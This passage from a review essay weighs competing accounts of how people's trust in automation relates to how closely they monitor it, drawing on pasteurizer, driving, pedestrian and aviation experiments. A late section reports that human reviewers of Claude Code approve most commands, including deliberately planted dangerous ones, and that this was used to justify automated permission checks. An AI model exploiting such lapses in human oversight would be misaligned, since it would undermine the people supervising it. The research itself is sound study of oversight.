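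For a single operator, then, monitoring rises as trust falls, then drops abruptly to zero. The smoother hump that Muir's view suggests could come from averaging over operators who give up on the automation at different points, or over occasions when the same operator has given up on it and come back.

People do not follow such calculations exactly. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, asked people to predict a randomly varying signal and let them choose how long to wait between samples, each of which had a cost. Participants tended to avoid long intervals even when these were best. If operators do the same with automation, they will check a highly trusted controller more often than the calculation justifies, which would flatten the curve at the top of the trust scale. Practice may bring people closer to the best rate. According to TU Delft's lecture slides *Cyber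 Ergonomics Sampling Behavior*, Moray concluded in 1986 that experienced observers are more sensitive to how signals behave.

### Complacent, sceptical and eutactic monitoring

An optimal rate also gives researchers a standard for judging how people monitor. Moray later called supervisors complacent if they look less often than the optimum, sceptical if they look more often, and eutactic (from the Greek for "well ordered") if they look at the optimal rate. With a controller that fails once in 100 minutes and the costs above, 6 looks an hour would be eutactic, 2 complacent and 20 sceptical.

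The terms matter because researchers had often inferred complacency from missed failures. Even the eutactic operator in this example leaves the average failure unnoticed for five minutes, and may miss a short one. To call an operator complacent, a researcher has to work out how often checking was worthwhile and show that the operator checked less often than that.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* described a model of a flight simulation in which participants did several tasks at once and automation handled one of them. The model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks. Applied to data from earlier experiments, it showed that participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, which does not fit the earlier conclusion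 that they monitored poorly out of complacency.

In the same model, the optimal strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. That conflicts with the decision model above, where the chance of failure helps determine whether a check is worthwhile. The best rate of checking evidently depends on which costs a model includes, so an operator can be judged complacent only relative to a particular model.

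Moray's terms also leave open whether the optimum should depend on the automation's real reliability or on the supervisor's opinion of it. Suppose an operator believes that the controller gets 98 percent of batches right, when the true figure is 90 percent. Given that belief, the operator is right not to check, but at the true rate, relying loses 2.5 minutes a batch and checking loses 1.5. An observer who knew the true rate would call the operator complacent, although the operator's only mistake is overestimating the controller's reliability. Showing the operator the controller's record would probably do more good than urging more vigilance.

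### Why distrust can last

An operator who distrusts the controller and runs the pump by hand gets no new evidence about the controller. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, build this into a mathematical model of how trust changes. They distinguish mode-independent automation, which people can observe whether or not they use it, from mode-dependent automation, which people can observe only while it is in use. Air traffic controllers, for example, can see how well their radar is working even when they disregard its information. The pump controller is mode-dependent, like the automatic sorter on a photocopier.

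In Gao and Lee's model, an operator who can observe the automation moves a fixed fraction of the way from the present belief towards the automation's true capability at each step. The fraction is larger when the display is clearer. An operator who cannot observe it drifts back towards the belief held at the start:

With information: new belief = old belief + b1 × (true capability − old belief)

Without information: new belief = old belief + b0 × (initial belief − old belief)

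Suppose the operator's belief has fallen to 0.15, just below the lower limit of 0.2, and an engineer then repairs the controller, raising its true capability to 0.95. If the operator can still observe the controller and b1 is 0.2, the belief rises to 0.31 in one step, and checking becomes worthwhile again. If the operator is working by hand and cannot observe the controller, the repair does not change the belief.

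In this model, distrust can wear off only if the operator's initial belief in the controller was high enough. If the operator began at 0.5 and b0 is 0.05, the belief rises back past 0.2 on the fourth step, and the operator tries the controller again. If the operator had heard before starting that the controller was useless and began at 0.1, the belief never recovers, however good the controller becomes.

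Gao and Lee add another obstacle. The operator in their model compares trust in the automation with confidence in working by hand, and switches only when one exceeds the other by a set margin. If the margin is 0.1 and confidence stays at 0.6, the operator stops using the controller when trust falls below 0.5 and resumes only when it rises above 0.7. Trust between those values is enough to keep the operator using the controller but not enough to bring the operator back.

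An operator without manual control does not get stuck in this way. The controller keeps running, the operator watches it closely out of distrust, and after a repair every good batch on the gauge raises the operator's opinion of it.

Where operators can take over, a plant could ask them to let the controller run an occasional batch while they check it. At p = 0.1 and with the original times, such a trial takes only half a minute longer than manual control. If the controller now works 98 percent of the time, an operator who never tries it again wastes 4.5 minutes on every batch. The number of trials needed depends on how firm the distrust is. An operator with a Beta(1,9) opinion needs two successes in a row to bring the expected success rate back above 0.2, while one with a Beta(10,90) opinion, who starts with the same expected rate, needs thirteen.

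## The inverse view: the more trust, the less monitoring

Muir's experiments did not produce the U-shaped curve she had predicted. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, she and Moray reported that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Later experiments with drivers and pedestrians mostly suggest the same inverse relationship.

### The pasteurizer experiments

According to Lee, who rebuilt the simulated pasteurizer, raw milk flows from a main vat through a pump to a heater, and a valve then sorts it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the main vat. The operator tries to pasteurize as much milk as possible without letting the main vat run dry, which would shut down the plant.

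The operator always runs the heater by hand, but can choose how to run the pump. In manual mode the operator types in a target rate, and in automatic mode a controller matches the pump rate to the flow of milk entering the system.

Muir and Moray built faults into the pump's responses and into the display that showed its rate. Each could be accurate, wrong by a constant amount or wrong by a varying amount, which gave nine plants. In Lee's version, a constant fault raised the rate by 10 percent, so an operator who asked for 20 litres a second got 22. A variable fault scattered the rate randomly around the target, typically by about 0.4 litres a second when the target was 20. An operator can correct for the constant fault by asking for about 18.2 litres a second, but cannot correct for a random one in advance.

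After each run, Lee's participants answered a translated version of the original trust questionnaire by marking 100-millimetre lines. The questions covered the pump's competence, predictability, dependability and other qualities, and ended with overall trust in the pump.

Muir and Moray found that trust depended mainly on how competent the pump seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even a fault that did not affect how well the plant ran. According to Lee, random faults lowered trust more than constant ones. Distrust of one function of the pump also spread to its other function, but not to other parts of the plant.

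The paper's abstract gives the direction of the relationship between trust and monitoring, but not its strength or how the experimenters recorded monitoring. How they recorded it matters because, by Lee's account, the operators in the original experiment left the pump on automatic only about 12 percent of the time. Someone who runs the pump by hand has to look at the display to see whether the flow has reached the target. If the experimenters counted those looks as monitoring, operators who distrusted the automation would seem to monitor it most, even though they were not using it. If they counted only looks made while the pump was on automatic, the result would come from a small part of each session, and mostly from times when operators trusted the controller enough to leave it on.

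The faulty displays complicate the result further, because an operator who thinks that the display wanders at random learns less from each look and may judge the flow from the level of milk in the main vat instead. Distrust of the display could therefore reduce how often operators looked at the pump, while distrust of the pump's responses could increase it. Because distrust of one spread to the other, a single rating of overall trust could not separate the two effects.

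The sample was also small. Lee lists six participants, all male engineering students, who could earn a bonus for good performance.

### The replications

Lee repeated the experiment twice, first with male students and then with equal numbers of male and female engineering students, whose training was closer to that of Muir's participants. Both replications tested the order in which trust develops. Dependability was generally a better predictor than faith, except at the end of training in the second replication, when faith was the best predictor.

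Neither replication tested the inverse relationship. Lee recorded trust ratings, the share of milk successfully pasteurized, the number of manual adjustments to the pump and how long it ran on automatic, but not how often participants looked at anything. The results show how far the original findings about use of the automation hold for other people.

| | Muir and Moray | First replication | Second replication |
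|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Bonus for good performance | Yes | No | No |
| Time with the pump on automatic | 12% | 64% | 27% |
| Milk successfully pasteurized | 97% | 94% | 87% |
| Correlation between trust and automatic use | "High" | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The strong link between trust and use shrank in the first replication and was close to zero in the second. Even the figure of 0.31 is less reliable than its 324 ratings suggest, because they came from only nine people after Lee excluded three participants whose plants had crashed. Three participants ran the pump only by hand and another three only on automatic, so a faulty plant could lower their trust without changing what they did.

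Lee's interviews suggest that the first group used the automatic pump so much more than Muir's participants because its members found the plant hard to run and expected the controller to get them a better score. In the second replication, Lee also asked about self-confidence. Participants left the pump on automatic 31 percent of the time when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves to control it, and 25 percent of the time when their self-confidence was higher. If use depends this much on who takes part and how hard they find the task, monitoring may too, so the inverse relationship in the original experiment needs support from other settings.

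### Why distrust might make people look more

Muir argues that operators have a reason not to monitor a machine that is sure to fail, because they already know what the gauge will show. Advocates of the inverse view have to explain why operators would keep monitoring it.

One reason is danger. In the decision model above, an operator who can correct a failure but cannot switch the controller off beforehand has the most to gain from checking when trust is lowest. A passenger who thinks the driver is drunk is in the same position, and will probably watch the road the whole journey to have time to shout a warning.

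Another reason starts, as Muir's does, from uncertainty. In *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues (2019) take from communication research the premise that people who are unsure about someone look for information to become surer. They add the premise that trust falls as uncertainty rises, so people who trust less will seek more information. Muir's argument shares the first premise but not the second, because an operator who firmly distrusts a machine is not uncertain about it.

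Which premise is right may depend on why people distrust the machine. Jayaraman and colleagues studied cars that drove aggressively, which makes it hard to predict whether they will stop. A pedestrian who distrusts such a car has good reason to watch it, so the inverse view fits erratic machines better. The pump controller that floods the tank every day is just as untrustworthy but entirely predictable, and Muir's view fits machines like that better.

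People may also give very low ratings to machines that usually work, especially when failures are serious. Suppose that passengers would give an automated car the highest trust rating if they expected one crash in 10,000 trips, a middling rating at one in 100, and the lowest rating at one in 10, even though nine trips in ten would still end safely. The variance p(1 − p), which measures outcome uncertainty, is about 0.0001 at the highest rating, 0.01 at the middle one and 0.09 at the lowest. Uncertainty about the next trip therefore grows as trust falls, and trust reaches its lowest rating long before the chance of a safe trip falls to one half, where uncertainty is greatest. Muir's reasoning would then lead to an inverse relationship between trust and monitoring.

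This argument is strongest for cars, aircraft and other machines that can kill people. If the sorter on a photocopier jams one time in ten, most people will keep using it with mild irritation, and those who rate their trust in it at zero probably mean that it never works. The relationship between trust and monitoring could therefore differ in shape between machines, even if people always look most when they are least certain.

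A third account treats looking away as a risk that people take. Kohn and colleagues organise measures of trust around Mayer and colleagues' 1995 model of trust within organisations. In this model, trust is a willingness to take a risk with someone, which is separate from actually taking that risk. A driver who stops watching an automated car gives up the chance to catch its mistakes, so more trust should mean less watching, with no turning point. The model also separates trust from the risk that people see in a situation, so a driver might watch more closely in heavy rain while trusting the car just as much.

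Kohn and colleagues also hold that trust matters only while a person is unsure whether the machine will perform, and that certainty and control otherwise take its place. An advocate of the inverse view could use this to set aside the low-trust end of Muir's curve, arguing that an operator who is certain the pump will flood and runs it by hand neither trusts nor distrusts it. But that operator would still take part in experiments and mark the lowest point on the trust scale, and redefining trust does not explain how much such operators monitor the machine.

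### Drivers who trust the car look away

Most of the evidence for the inverse view since the pasteurizer experiments comes from driving. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) links higher trust in automated vehicles to less attention to the road, citing among others a 2016 study by Hergeth and colleagues. In that study, 35 people did a visually demanding task in a driving simulator while the car drove itself. They rated their trust in the automation, and an eye tracker recorded how often they checked on it.

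Participants who reported more trust checked less often. Hergeth and colleagues examined three kinds of trust separately, which Lee's thesis explains. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, situational trust depends on the circumstances, and learned trust comes from knowledge and experience of the particular system. The relationship between trust and gaze was consistent overall. Participants' trust also changed over the session, and when it rose, they checked less.

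That last result is more useful for comparing the views because it concerns changes over time. A difference between people could come from temperament, as with the anxious operator who checks everything, but a change over the session is harder to explain that way. It could still reflect growing familiarity with the simulator, which might both raise trust and reduce checking.

*Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* used gaze measures from Hergeth and colleagues. Drivers in its two situational awareness conditions trusted the car more than the control group did, but the groups differed significantly only in the share of time they spent looking at the road, not in how often they looked. The inverse relationship may therefore appear in different measures of monitoring in different experiments.

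Walker, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, added a measure of bodily arousal: electrodermal activity, the change in how well the skin conducts electricity. Skin conducts better when a tense person sweats. Participants who trusted the car more watched the road less, paid more attention to another task and showed less electrodermal activity. Gaze and electrodermal activity together predicted the trust ratings better than either did alone, so gaze on its own does not reflect everything the ratings measure.

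In *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, drivers with lower trust scanned the areas relevant to driving more often, and those with higher trust spent longer watching videos. The low-trust drivers also reported a higher workload and, early in the experiment, had wider pupils, which often accompany mental effort. The researchers thought these drivers seemed more nervous.

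Distrust may lead people to monitor more by making them nervous, because people keep their eyes on what frightens them. A frightened person has no obvious reason to look away as failure becomes more certain, so this explanation would not predict Muir's decline in monitoring at the lowest levels of trust. But some people may be nervous in a simulator whatever the car does. Their nervousness could make them both report low trust and watch the road, in which case the link between the two would not support the inverse view.

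To test whether trust itself changes what people look at, experimenters have to manipulate it. Lee describes an experiment in which Körber and colleagues (2018) gave drivers information that either promoted trust or did not before they used an automated driving system. Drivers given the trust-promoting information relied on the system differently and paid less attention than the others. Because the difference came from what the experimenters told them, temperament is a much less likely explanation than in a study that only compares ratings.

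Muir defines trust as an expectation about what the machine will do, so information that raises this expectation also raises trust. This weakens the objection that the introduction might have reduced attention directly, because drivers who hear that the car keeps its lane well have less reason to check the lane, whatever they feel about the car. The larger limitation is that encouraging drivers to trust a car tests the upper part of the scale, where Muir would also expect less watching.

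The main worry behind this research is that drivers will look too little. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* followed people through repeated drives with a reliable system that steered and controlled the car's speed but still needed their supervision. Their trust rose a little in the early sessions, then stayed fairly level. At the end of the last drive, the system failed. Going by the reported percentages, 19 of 22 participants stepped in only after passing a speed limit sign, and so broke the limit. Eight of those 19 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two participants hit an obstacle. Under the inverse view, people who have come to trust a car should react slowly. But a slow reaction is indirect evidence about monitoring, because a driver may see the obstacle and wait for the car to brake.

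### Pedestrians and driverless cars

Pedestrians cannot take control of an automated car in front of them, though its driver may be able to. Jayaraman and colleagues had 30 people, nearly all students, walk through a virtual street, wearing a headset and using a treadmill that let them move in any direction. Participants had to carry three numbered balls across a two-lane road one at a time. The task took six crossings and disguised the experimenters' interest in how participants crossed.

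Driverless cars approached at 35 miles an hour. Defensive cars reacted to a pedestrian at 50 metres, normal cars at 30 and aggressive cars at 10. Every participant met all three types of car, with and without a traffic signal, and after each condition rated the cars on a trust questionnaire adapted from Muir's. An eye tracker recorded the share of time participants spent looking at the cars, the crossing ahead and five other areas.

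The table gives some of the correlations between trust and the share of time spent looking at an area. An asterisk marks those significant at the 5 percent level.

| Where participants looked | Defensive cars | Normal cars | Aggressive cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching cars, while waiting to cross | −0.07 | −0.24 | −0.13 |
| Approaching cars, while crossing | −0.23 | −0.34* | −0.25* |
| Straight ahead, while waiting to cross | 0.24* | 0.42* | 0.27* |
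| Straight ahead, while crossing | 0.13 | 0.38* | 0.20 |

Participants who trusted the cars more looked at them less and stared ahead more. All six correlations between trust and looking at approaching cars are negative, as the inverse view predicts, but they are modest. A correlation of −0.34 means that trust accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in looking, and −0.25 means about 6 percent. None of the correlations was significant while participants were waiting to cross, when looking at the traffic should be most useful for making a decision.

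Jayaraman and colleagues calculated 63 correlations of this kind, and 15 were significant. Chance alone would produce about three, so the pattern is probably real. But the 15 are not independent pieces of evidence, because a person who looks ahead more must look at something else less.

Comparing the three types of car gives the opposite pattern. Participants rated the aggressive cars as the most aggressive, and the more aggressive they thought the driving, the less they trusted the cars. Yet they spent 13 percent of their time looking at approaching aggressive cars, against 18 percent for normal cars and 25 percent for defensive ones. This probably has little to do with trust. A defensive car slows to 4 metres a second when someone is waiting to cross, which gives them more time to look at it than at an aggressive car, which goes by at full speed. However, participants spent more time checking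 an empty road for cars when the cars were aggressive, 4.4 percent against 2 percent.

Average trust in this experiment was also high, at 5.68 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a correlation would not reveal a bend in the relationship at low trust.

### Reading trust from glances

After several experiments found that people who trust automation look at it less, researchers began to measure trust by gaze. Walker and colleagues point out that questionnaires cannot track moment-to-moment changes in trust and are awkward to use outside a laboratory. An eye tracker works continuously and does not interrupt the driver. Hergeth and colleagues concluded that gaze is a more direct measure of trust than other kinds of behaviour, and suggested that a system might eventually infer a driver's trust from it.

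Researchers studying ordinary traffic had made a similar assumption. Jayaraman and colleagues describe work by Tom and Granié, who found that pedestrians looked at vehicles more before crossing at places without a traffic signal. They take this and similar findings as a sign that people trust a crossing with a signal more. They also cite Hatfield and Murphy, who found that pedestrians were more distracted and paid less attention to the traffic at crossings without signals. If looking away always indicated trust, these pedestrians would have trusted the less regulated crossing more.

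The pedestrian experiment gives a clearer example of how an assumption about behaviour can be wrong. The researchers expected people who trusted the cars to wait less before crossing and to finish the task sooner. Instead, those people waited longer and took longer to finish, perhaps because they were less anxious to get it over with. Without the trust ratings, a researcher would have concluded from the waiting times that the most trusting participants were the most distrustful.

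The experiments start with people's trust and find how much they look, but a car with an eye tracker would have to estimate trust from how much people look. Trust ratings in the pedestrian experiment had a standard deviation of 1.10. If the correlation of −0.34 applied to all of them, someone who looked at the cars one standard deviation more than average would have an expected trust of about 5.31, compared with 5.68 for an average person. The standard deviation around that estimate would be 1.03, so with such a weak correlation the eye tracker would make the estimate only slightly more precise.

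Few glances indicate high trust if monitoring falls steadily as trust rises, but if Muir is right, they could also indicate firm distrust. For example, a pedestrian who is certain that driverless cars will not stop might cross only when the road is empty, and so have no approaching car to look at.

Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that cars could estimate pedestrians' trust from gaze and waiting times, then drive more aggressively towards people who trust them too much and more defensively towards those who trust them too little. If Muir is right, such a car could mistake a distrustful pedestrian for an overconfident one and drive aggressively towards them. An experimenter can avoid this mistake by also asking for a trust rating, but a car approaching a crossing cannot.

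## The weak-link view: trust is a poor guide to where people look

Even in experiments that support the inverse view, trust explains little of the difference in how much people look. Among the pedestrians who crossed in front of driverless cars, it accounted for at most 12 percent of the variation in how much they looked at the cars. A third view takes this weak link as the main result and holds that monitoring depends mostly on how busy people are, where the displays are, what the task requires and habit. On this view, trust matters little, or only sometimes, so neither Muir's curve nor a steady decline describes monitoring reliably.

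In the pump example, an operator with two tanks to fill has less time to check the gauge than an operator with one, and everyone who walks in glances at a gauge beside the door. The speed of the process also affects how often people look, as Senders found with his dials.

### A divided set of results

In a 2025 review, Lee and Gutzwiller examined 22 articles on the relation between trust and looking. In about half of them, people who trusted the automation more looked at it less. The rest showed no relation.

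Eleven of the 22 articles found a significant negative relation between trust and looking, and both sides can use this count. If the two were unrelated, a test at the 5 percent level would produce such a result in about one study in 40, so 22 articles should contain one at most. But researchers who find nothing are less likely to publish, so the true share of null results is probably higher than half. A designer also can't rely on a relation that fails to appear in half the experiments.

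A count also treats very different experiments as equivalent. Researchers have recorded the number and length of glances, the share of time people spend looking at an area, and how their gaze moves between areas. Some ask about trust before the task and others during or after it. Some classify a look at any display in a car as attention to the automation, while others include only looks at the road. The individual experiments therefore show more than the count does about why the results differ.

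### Displays of unequal reliability

In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people watch several automated displays at once. One was right 70 percent of the time, another 85 percent and a third 95 percent. Each participant worked under both low and high workload while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

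In the rough model of continuous checking above, the best rate of looking rises with the square root of the failure rate. A supervisor who followed it would give the least reliable display about 47 percent of the looks, the middle one 33 percent and the most reliable one 19 percent. Participants spread their attention about equally over the three displays throughout the experiment. They also detected failures about equally well whatever the display's reliability.

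Other features of the task made a clearer difference. Participants detected fewer failures when their workload was high. They also overlooked misses, where the automation fails to flag something, about 2.5 times as often as false alarms, where it flags something that isn't there. Only false alarms draw attention to themselves, so what people notice probably depends a good deal on what the display does.

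Foroughi and colleagues interpret the equal looking as a sign that people by default trust a set of displays as a whole, rather than judging each one separately. Trust and monitoring could still be linked, because both Muir's model and the inverse relationship would predict equal looking if participants had a single level of trust for all three displays. But trust would then not help predict which display a person will look at, which a supervisor of several machines often needs to know.

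### Noticing a failure changes trust

Two years later, in *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021) had 73 participants monitor three search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, one miss and one false alarm. Thirty-four percent of participants caught the miss, and 67 percent caught the false alarm.

Trust in the same automation rose among participants who did not detect its failures and fell among those who did. Participants who caught the false alarm scanned the screen in a more complex pattern during the two minutes around it. Noticing the false alarm may have caused part of this difference, because half of that period came after it. Participants who detected failures also looked longer at the centre feed and moved their eyes to it more often.

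These results suggest that trust and looking can each affect the other. Suppose two operators both start with a trust of 80 in the pump controller, but one habitually checks the gauge 12 times an hour and the other twice. The controller fails briefly. The first operator sees the failure, and their trust drops to 60. The second misses it, notices no problems that afternoon, and ends the day with a trust of 85. A researcher who collected ratings at the end of the day would find that the operator with less trust looked more, as the inverse view predicts, even though trust had no influence on how often either of them looked.

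Trust and looking can also be correlated because the automation's quality affects both. Drzakowski reports that in the second of the 1996 pasteurizer experiments, operators checked the automatic pump significantly more often when it had a higher fault rate. Faults lower trust, but they also give operators something to watch and correct, which might lead them to check the pump more often regardless of how much they trust it.

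### The same ratings, different looking

Workload can change monitoring in the same way. Drzakowski describes a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which participants with a low workload identified all of an automated system's errors, while those with a high one stopped monitoring it properly and missed many. A busy operator may trust a machine no more than an idle one does but have no time to look at it.

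Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, measured trust and looking while they varied how automation took over tasks. Twenty-four US Army aviators did four jobs at once on a computer: they responded to warning lights, tuned a radio, kept a moving circle on a target and managed fuel levels. When a program estimated that an aviator's workload was too high, it either gave one of the jobs to the automation or suggested that the aviator do so. The automation scored around 80 percent on each job (85 for tracking). In half of the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the program's thresholds.

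After each ten-minute session, the pilots rated how well they thought the system performed, as part of a questionnaire on trust. The table compares their average ratings with the share of looking time they spent on the fuel job while it was automated.

| Session | Looking time on automated fuel job | Rated performance (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Program switches jobs, no panel | 18% | 3.9 |
| Pilot decides, no panel | 12% | 4.1 |
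| Program switches jobs, panel shown | 33% | 4.0 |
| Pilot decides, panel shown | 14% | 4.2 |

Pilots looked at the automated fuel job about twice as much when the program switched jobs by itself, an average of 26 percent against 13. Their ratings differed only slightly, and not significantly. They may have looked more because they could get the fuel job back at any moment and had to know the state of the tanks, whatever they thought of the automation. However, the difference in looking was only just significant, and there was no significant difference for the other three jobs.

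Vogl and colleagues conclude that pilots trusted the automation more when they could decide for themselves. They counted less time spent looking at an automated job as more trust, and combined this with questionnaire ratings and a measure of reliance. The combined score changed significantly, but the ratings alone did not. This method may be reasonable under the inverse view, but under the weak-link view it illustrates the problem with inferring trust from glances, because the change in looking may have had nothing to do with trust.

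The pilots also divided their looking unevenly among jobs that the automation did about equally well. When each job was automated, the warning lights took on average about 5 percent of their looking time, tracking 11 percent, the radio 15 percent and fuel 19 percent. Some of this difference may reflect how long each job was automated. Foroughi and colleagues had found that people looked equally at displays that were not equally reliable, so in both studies you could not tell which automation worked best from how much people looked at it.

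When the extra panel was on the screen, pilots looked back at the tracking job about 19 percent less often and at the fuel job about 12 percent less often, including when they did those jobs by hand. Their trust ratings did not change significantly. A panel that explains the automation is one more thing to look at, so it can take attention away from the process the automation controls.

Trust ratings can also disagree with behaviour other than looking. Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025) used drivers' hand position as a sign of trust in an automated car, and report that it did not agree with the drivers' own ratings. That weakens the case for using behaviour in place of ratings, but it isn't direct evidence about how much drivers look, because hand position isn't monitoring.

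### Trust before and after the task

If trust guides monitoring, people who begin a task with more trust should monitor differently from those who begin with less. Tang, Lu and You (2026), in *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, tested 30 young men who had never used driver assistance systems. They rated their trust in the automation on a 12-item questionnaire and then drove in a simulator at three levels of automation. They had to keep their hands on the wheel and monitor the system in the semi-automated car, but not in the fully automated one.

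Participants spent 32 percent of their looking time on the instruments in the semi-automated car and 7 percent in the fully automated one. Initial trust ratings barely correlated with the size of this difference (−0.03). The demands of the driving task seemed to affect where participants looked much more than their trust in the car did.

But the design exaggerates the contrast. The system's display was a tablet next to the instruments in the semi-automated car and was on the windshield in the fully automated car, so the tablet's position may explain some of the extra looking. All the participants also drove the fully automated car first and the semi-automated one last, so practice or tiredness could have contributed. And a rating that someone gives before using a system may change within the first few minutes of use.

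Drzakowski measured students' trust in an automatic weapons detector before and after they used it. The 253 students searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. The detector indicated whether a bag contained a weapon, and the student decided whether to search or clear the bag. Students earned 100 points for finding a weapon and lost 100 for missing one. Some students had a detector that was right 85 percent of the time, and others had one that was right 65 percent of the time and sometimes failed to scan a bag.

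At first the students could choose whether to use the detector, and they used it so rarely that Drzakowski had almost no monitoring to study. Drzakowski then had the detector scan every bag, and the monitoring results come from the 124 students in that version. Drzakowski measured monitoring both as the share of bags on which a student disagreed with the detector and as the share of the detector's errors that the student caught.

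Trust before the task did not significantly predict either measure. The coefficients were −0.12 and −0.15, where −1 would mean that monitoring falls by one standard deviation when trust rises by one. Trust after the task did predict them, with coefficients of −0.54 for all disagreements and −0.36 for correct ones. In the abstract, Drzakowski calls the effects of trust on use and monitoring positive, but in both the analysis and the conclusion, students who trusted more monitored less. The experiment therefore gives limited support to the inverse view, that more trust goes with less monitoring.

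The test is limited for two reasons. A detector that is wrong on 35 percent of bags gives a careful student more to disagree with than one that is wrong on 15 percent, and students also trust it less. Together, these effects probably inflate the larger coefficient. More importantly, how often students disagreed with the detector doesn't show how often they examined the bags. The bag stayed on the screen while the detector worked, and students had little else to look at, so even the most trusting could have examined every bag before accepting the detector's answer.

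Personality did not explain the differences any better than initial trust. Drzakowski found correlations close to zero between monitoring and conscientiousness, extraversion or a general tendency to rely on machines. Tang and colleagues found that more extraverted men had a smaller increase in looking at the instruments in the semi-automated car (a correlation of −0.40), but a rank-based correlation was −0.30 and not significant. The traits measured in these experiments do not reliably predict monitoring, although supporters of the weak-link view often point to habit and temperament.

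### When more trust goes with more looking

Cai, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Shifts in Driver Attention and Trust Across Manual and Autonomous Driving*, found a relationship in the opposite direction. Thirty-four people took part in a simulation of Level 3 driving, in which the car drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. The simulation included automated driving, manual driving and the transitions between them.

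Participants with higher trust looked at the displays inside the car sooner, more often and for longer, especially at the areas on a tablet. The relation was clearest during automated driving and transfers of control. In a similar result from Patton's review, people with more trust in an automated adviser opened its additional information more often.

Cai and colleagues' result conflicts with the inverse view if the drivers were reading the car's status on a display, because more trust then went with more monitoring of the automation. It fits the inverse view if they were looking at the display instead of the road, as trusting drivers do in most other experiments, where the screen shows a video or some other distraction. Researchers could therefore count the same glance as monitoring in one study and as neglect in another.

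Cai and colleagues also suggest that the relation is not linear, and that very high trust may reduce attention to the displays that matter most for monitoring. This would fit both the upper half of Muir's curve and the inverse view. It would also mean that a single correlation for the whole sample combines people who look more as trust rises with people who look less.

### Approving an AI agent's commands

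Programmers who supervise AI agents leave detailed records of their monitoring. Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it needs the user's permission before running a command, so each request is a chance to check the automation.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users fail to read the requests, because most of the commands are probably safe. To test whether users read them, Anthropic had a research vendor give coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it.

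Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Habit would explain the drop, since someone who has clicked "approve" fifty times may do it again without reading. Growing trust would explain it too. In the worked model above, a newcomer with a Beta(1,1) opinion who sees 50 safe commands in a row should expect the next to be safe with a probability of about 98 percent. Anthropic did not measure trust, so the figures can't separate the two explanations.

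Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3 percent of single commands. The same people supervise the same agent in both cases, so their general trust in it can't easily explain the gap. The form of the request may matter, because users can stop and think about a plan, while a command interrupts work in progress. But people also reject plans for reasons other than error, such as a change of mind, so the two rates don't measure scrutiny alone.

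Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command than real users. The fall over a session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

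Experience changes both how and how much people supervise Claude Code. According to The Decoder's report on data that Anthropic released in February 2026, new users let the program run without asking for any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the program more often when something seems unusual, although The Decoder describes the increase as small. Monitoring therefore seems to fall with experience when measured by approvals, but to rise slightly when measured by interruptions.

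The headline in Digital Watch attributes the longer stretches of independent work to trust, but usage records contain no trust ratings. The Decoder mentions growing trust as one possible reason, but adds that users may set more ambitious tasks as they gain experience and that the product may have improved.

### How mixed measures can hide a relation

Supporters of a real link between trust and monitoring can reply that half of the experiments miss it because they measure the wrong things or test too few people. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, combined three experiments in which people supervised an automated monitoring task. Participants who trusted the automation's performance more looked at the task less. Trust in how the automation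 worked, or in its purpose, had no such relation to looking.

A questionnaire that combines all three kinds of trust would therefore weaken the measured correlation between trust and looking. Suppose only trust in performance is related to looking, with a correlation of −0.4, and the three kinds of trust vary independently and equally. The correlation between looking and the average of the three is then −0.4 divided by √3, or −0.23. An experimenter would need about 24 participants for an even chance of detecting the first correlation, and about 72 for the second. In practice, people who trust a machine's performance probably also tend to trust its purpose, so the correlation would weaken less.

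The results also depend on when trust is measured. In the 2025 experiment by Sato and colleagues, trust in the signal's performance rose over three sessions as looking declined, which a single rating at the start could not have shown. Among Drzakowski's students, trust was related to monitoring only when they rated it after the task. Researchers who pool looks at the road with looks at a tablet may also be adding a decrease in one to an increase in the other.

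Small samples would produce conflicting results even if every study used the same measures. Patton's average correlation between trust and monitoring by eye movements was −0.31. If that were the true value in every setting, an experiment with 40 participants would find a significant relation only about half the time, and one with 30 participants about 38 percent of the time. Many experiments in this field are about that size. *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, by Hergeth and colleagues, did find a consistent relation with 35 drivers. Tang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.03 with 30 participants, but the confidence interval runs from about −0.39 to 0.33, which does not rule out Patton's average. Experiments could also disagree if they sampled different parts of a single curved relation.

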